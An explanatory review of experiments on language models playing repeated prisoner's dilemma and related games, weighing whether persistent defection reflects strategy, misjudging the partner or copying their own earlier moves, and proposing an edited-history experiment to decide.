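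One planted defection may be too weak a test, because a model that picks up patterns from its context might need several examples before it follows them. The experimenter can plant more, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals. But a history of five defections against a partner that always cooperated also shows that the partner doesn't retaliate. Defecting again earns 5 points instead of 3, so a model that plays well would defect, as would one that copies itself.

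Having the partner defect repeatedly instead avoids this problem. Suppose the partner has defected five times in a row while the model cooperated. Cooperating again would earn nothing if the partner defects again, and a player using any of the four rules would already have defected at least once unless it was very forgiving. Under generous tit-for-tat, the chance of cooperating after all five defections is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. A model that keeps cooperating here, and also keeps defecting after its own planted defections, is probably repeating its own past moves.

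## What repeated-game experiments with language models show

Language models sometimes defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and never return to cooperation. They may be repeating their own earlier moves, following a strategy that favours defection anyway, or reacting to the partner. Experimenters who don't alter a model's past moves can't easily separate these causes, but the details of their games still provide evidence for or against each one.

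### A partner that defects once

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten-round games against several simple opponents. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result was the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options or changed the units of the payoffs.

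GPT-4 kept defecting after its opponent defected first, as a grim-trigger player would. From round 3 its context also contained its own defections, but copying them would have produced the same log as permanent retaliation, so the result isn't direct evidence of self-conditioning.

GPT-4 also had a reason to defect, since defecting earns more than cooperating against an opponent that always cooperates. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. The length of the game matters too, because if both players know which round is last, neither gains by cooperating in it. Cooperating in the round before can't earn a reward either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium here, meaning neither player could do better by changing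 only its own moves.

GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3. This suggests that it had retaliated in round 2. If so, it saw the same history of moves as under the original prompt, where it had kept defecting, so one defection of its own was not enough to cause the next. This is a weak test of imitation, since a model may need several examples before it follows a pattern. The software also always picked the most likely answer, so each version of the prompt gives little more evidence than a single game.

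In another game, Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The opponent alternated between the options, while GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. GPT-4 could predict the alternation correctly from round 5, but it started to alternate, from round 6, only when the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice. When the researchers shifted the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 repeated that one instead, so its preference must have determined the choice. Imitation can at most have prolonged the repetition, if the earlier choices in the context held GPT-4 to the same option until the prediction step interrupted it.

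### When the record hides the partner's rule

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter thinking model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 over 250 games of 30 rounds each. The payoffs were the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The prompt listed only the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%.

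The researchers split each chain of thought into sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked the model which rule its partner was using and what its own next move would be, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows the average probability of defecting before and after the model reasoned, calculated from their figures for the best reply. It leaves out grim trigger because the best reply to it changes during the game.

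| Partner | Best reply | Chance of defecting before reasoning | Chance of defecting after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 29% | 65% |

The figures before reasoning are evidence against imitation. Against the partner that always cooperated, the model's chance of defecting after reasoning averaged 92% in rounds 11 to 20 and 98% in rounds 21 to 30. For much of the game, its own moves in the ten rounds in its context were therefore almost all defections. If the model were copying its record, it should have leaned towards defecting before reasoning, but it leaned towards cooperating, about as much as it did against the other partners. However, the model normally reasons before it moves, so an answer forced before reasoning may not reflect how it uses the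 record.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The average probability it gave to tit-for-tat, the correct rule, fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 48% and then 43%, while its chance of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. As mutual defections accumulated in the log, the model increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either partner, because a tit-for-tat player cooperates only after the model has cooperated, so the model's own defections had removed the evidence that cooperating would benefit it.

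In one game against tit-for-tat, the model identified the right rule by about the fiftieth sentence of its reasoning in round 10. Some sentences later it returned to its own defection in round 3, and it soon abandoned the right rule. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong rule, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning.

This may be self-conditioning in the broad sense, because earlier defections in the context seem to lead the model to defect again, which is a mistake against tit-for-tat. The likely cause is a wrong belief about the partner rather than copying. But the researchers didn't edit any moves, so it is uncertain whether the earlier defections had any effect. In games with many early defections, the model might have misread its partner anyway.

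Defecting was the right reply if the partner really did always defect, so it's worth asking how sure the model needed to be. After a round of mutual defection, the expected points from there on are

returning to cooperation with tit-for-tat = 0 + 3 × (0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 7

defecting for good = 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … ≈ 3.3

Returning to cooperation therefore gains about 3.7 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the partner always defects, trying it for two rounds loses 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 points. The attempt is worth making when the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.7), or about 32%. The model's average estimate of that chance in the last ten rounds was 43%, but the games had split into those in which it recognised tit-for-tat and those in which it didn't. In the second group, defecting may have been a sensible response to a mistaken belief.

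Long runs of defection can also be good play. In one game against the partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in all 23 that remained. Defecting earned it 5 points a round instead of 3, although in the log the run looks like a slip that the model kept repeating.

### Changing the form of the record

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested whether the way a prompt presents the game history affects play. GPT-5.2 played ten-round games, with 30 runs per condition. The history was either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates. Most of these variations changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points.

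This doesn't show that past moves are unimportant, because every version listed the same moves. The experiment could also have missed a real difference. If half the runs in each condition settled into constant cooperation and half into constant defection, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be

0.5 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points.

The description of the player's character mattered far more. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, reformatting that description from plain prose to a bulleted list lowered cooperation by 76 points. The gap between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, around 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and around 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. A model that defects throughout one experiment may therefore be responding to an incidental feature of its prompt, such as formatting.

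The study's software also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, and this defection presumably appeared in the history as the model's own move. Ye, Cao and colleagues logged which answers were unreadable, so their data could show what a model does after a defection it didn't choose. Unreadable answers may be more common in confusing situations, so these defections would be only a rough substitute for ones planted at random.

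### Putting names to strategies

Another approach is to infer a model's strategy from its moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Mistral Large's average defection rate across all its games jumped in round 2. The researchers suggest that it was retaliating for a defection in round 1, or testing its partner to limit its worst possible loss.

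Copying is a poor explanation for the jump. If every player had repeated its own first move, the average would have been the same in round 2 as in round 1. Retaliation would raise it, for example if a selfish player defected in round 1 and its partner defected in reply. The set-up made this likely, because the prompts told some players to be selfish and others to be cooperative. Since the jump is an average over many games, we can't tell from it which games contained retaliation.

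Huynh and colleagues also trained a classifier on simulated games between players that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. It recognised these rules about 94% of the time even when 5% of the moves were random. They then applied it to games played by language models, keeping only cases where its confidence was above 90%. Win-stay lose-shift made up 46.5% of the strategies it assigned to Llama 3.1 405B, though in their conclusion they describe the same model as often defaulting to constant defection.

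The classifier has no category for a player that copies its own past moves, or for grim trigger. Players of either kind get the closest of the four labels or drop out of the analysis. A player that copies itself can look like a tit-for-tat player if its partner copies it too, as in the earlier example, so even a confident label doesn't rule out self-copying.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) included grim trigger when classifying 15-round games with a similar choice between sharing and taking. Some games played by Google's Gemma models matched it, but the researchers inferred this from the moves, so a model copying its own defections could have received the same label. Lasting defection was not the norm in these games, and both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Copying earlier moves could help sustain cooperation as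 well as defection.

### Thinking and non-thinking players

If reasoning made models less influenced by their own earlier moves, thinking models might recover from defection more easily. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared thinking and non-thinking models from three developers, with all the models playing one another. The table shows how often each model cooperated in single-round games and in games with a 75% chance of another round after each one.

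| Model | Thinking | One round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 21.9% | 36.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 37.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 25.0% | 65.9% |

The thinking models cooperated less in both kinds of game, though Claude 3.7 cooperated more than Claude 3.5 in games of exactly two or four rounds. The models in each pair also differ in ways besides thinking, so it would be cleaner to compare one model with and without reasoning.

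One-round games contain no earlier moves to copy. o1 and R1 never cooperated in them, so they must have defected for another reason, probably the standard argument that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round. The longer games don't show whether a model can recover from a slip. They last only four rounds on average, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, and a model that defects from the start never makes a slip it could recover from.

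Zheng and colleagues also tested the models at rock-paper-scissors, where their play depended on earlier moves but did not simply copy them. After losing to another model, GPT-4o and o1 switched more than 70% of the time to the option that their previous choice beats. They may have picked up this habit from their own record in the game, or they may have started with it.

The models were also slow to adapt. One computer opponent usually repeated its choice after losing and switched to the option that its previous choice beats after winning. Human players beat it by an average of 6.4 rounds, while the models lost to it by 6.4. R1 did worst, losing by about 20 rounds out of 50, so thinking didn't reliably help a model work out its opponent's rule.

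### Strategy, human habit or imitation

The case that models defect strategically is strongest where defecting is the better choice, as it is in a single round, in a game of known length, and against a partner that always cooperates, always defects or plays at random. In each of these situations, at least some models defected persistently, and the thinking models did so most consistently. Defecting against tit-for-tat was usually a mistake, but the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied seems to have defected because it misjudged its partner.

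Models could also have learned these habits from human play. People are more willing to forgive a defection when they know that others make mistakes, so Akata and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 that information, and it also became more forgiving. But other results fit human play less well. When the chance of another round rose from zero to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 9% to 38% in the laboratory experiment that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison, while the models' average rose only from 33% to 38%. The match at 38% is largely a coincidence, since the models' individual cooperation rates ranged from 0.8% to 98.7%.

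Most of the evidence for imitation comes from outside these games, where models have copied planted answers, repeated "Roger" to a pilot and kept asking for information they already had. A game log may well prompt the same behaviour, because it lists a player's own moves in a fixed format. GPT-4's repeated choice in Battle of the Sexes is the game result that best fits imitation, but its preference for one option also explains it.

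Strategy and misjudgement of the partner therefore explain the observed defection better than copying does. The evidence against copying is weakest for models that answer immediately, where it comes largely from a few games with a model from 2023. These models also seem the most likely to copy, since thinking models resisted wrong totals in the running-sum task.

### An experiment that could decide

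An experimenter could settle the question by testing four versions of the edited histories described earlier, changing only the last round. Imitation should make the own-move effect positive whichever move the partner made.

A cautious player could also show a positive effect in both cases without copying anything. It might keep defecting after its own defection because it expects retaliation, yet forgive a partner who defected alone. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with a partner whose moves come from coin tosses made before the game, and tell the model so. The model's past moves then can't influence the partner, so a strategic player has no reason to take them into account, but an imitator would still follow them. A model that defects every time against this partner would show no own-move effect, as the thinking model nearly did after reasoning.

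The number of replies needed for each version of the history is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of defecting after the model's own defection and after its own cooperation. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and setting z₂ to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect an effect of ten percentage points in the hardest case, with chances of 55% and 45%, the experimenter needs about 520 replies per version. Since the effect has to appear after both of the partner's moves, the chance of detecting it in both comparisons is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

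Four versions take about 2,080 replies for each kind of partner, or 4,160 for both. Running the same model with reasoning on and off doubles this to about 8,300. The replies should come from many prompts, because a single wording can distort the result a lot, as the 76-point gap between two descriptions of the same character shows. The experimenter could write 520 different set-ups, varying the payoffs, the names of the options and the number of rounds, and use all four versions of each.

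A second part would use whole games, because single replies can't show whether defection lasts. The model would play 30 rounds against tit-for-tat with the full history in view, so it could see that its partner reciprocates. In one group of games, the software would change one of the model's early cooperative moves to a defection. In another, it would do the same but tell the model that the move was an error. A third group would have no change. The measure would be the share of games in which both players defect in each of the last five rounds. Each group would need about 200 games for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% between two groups.
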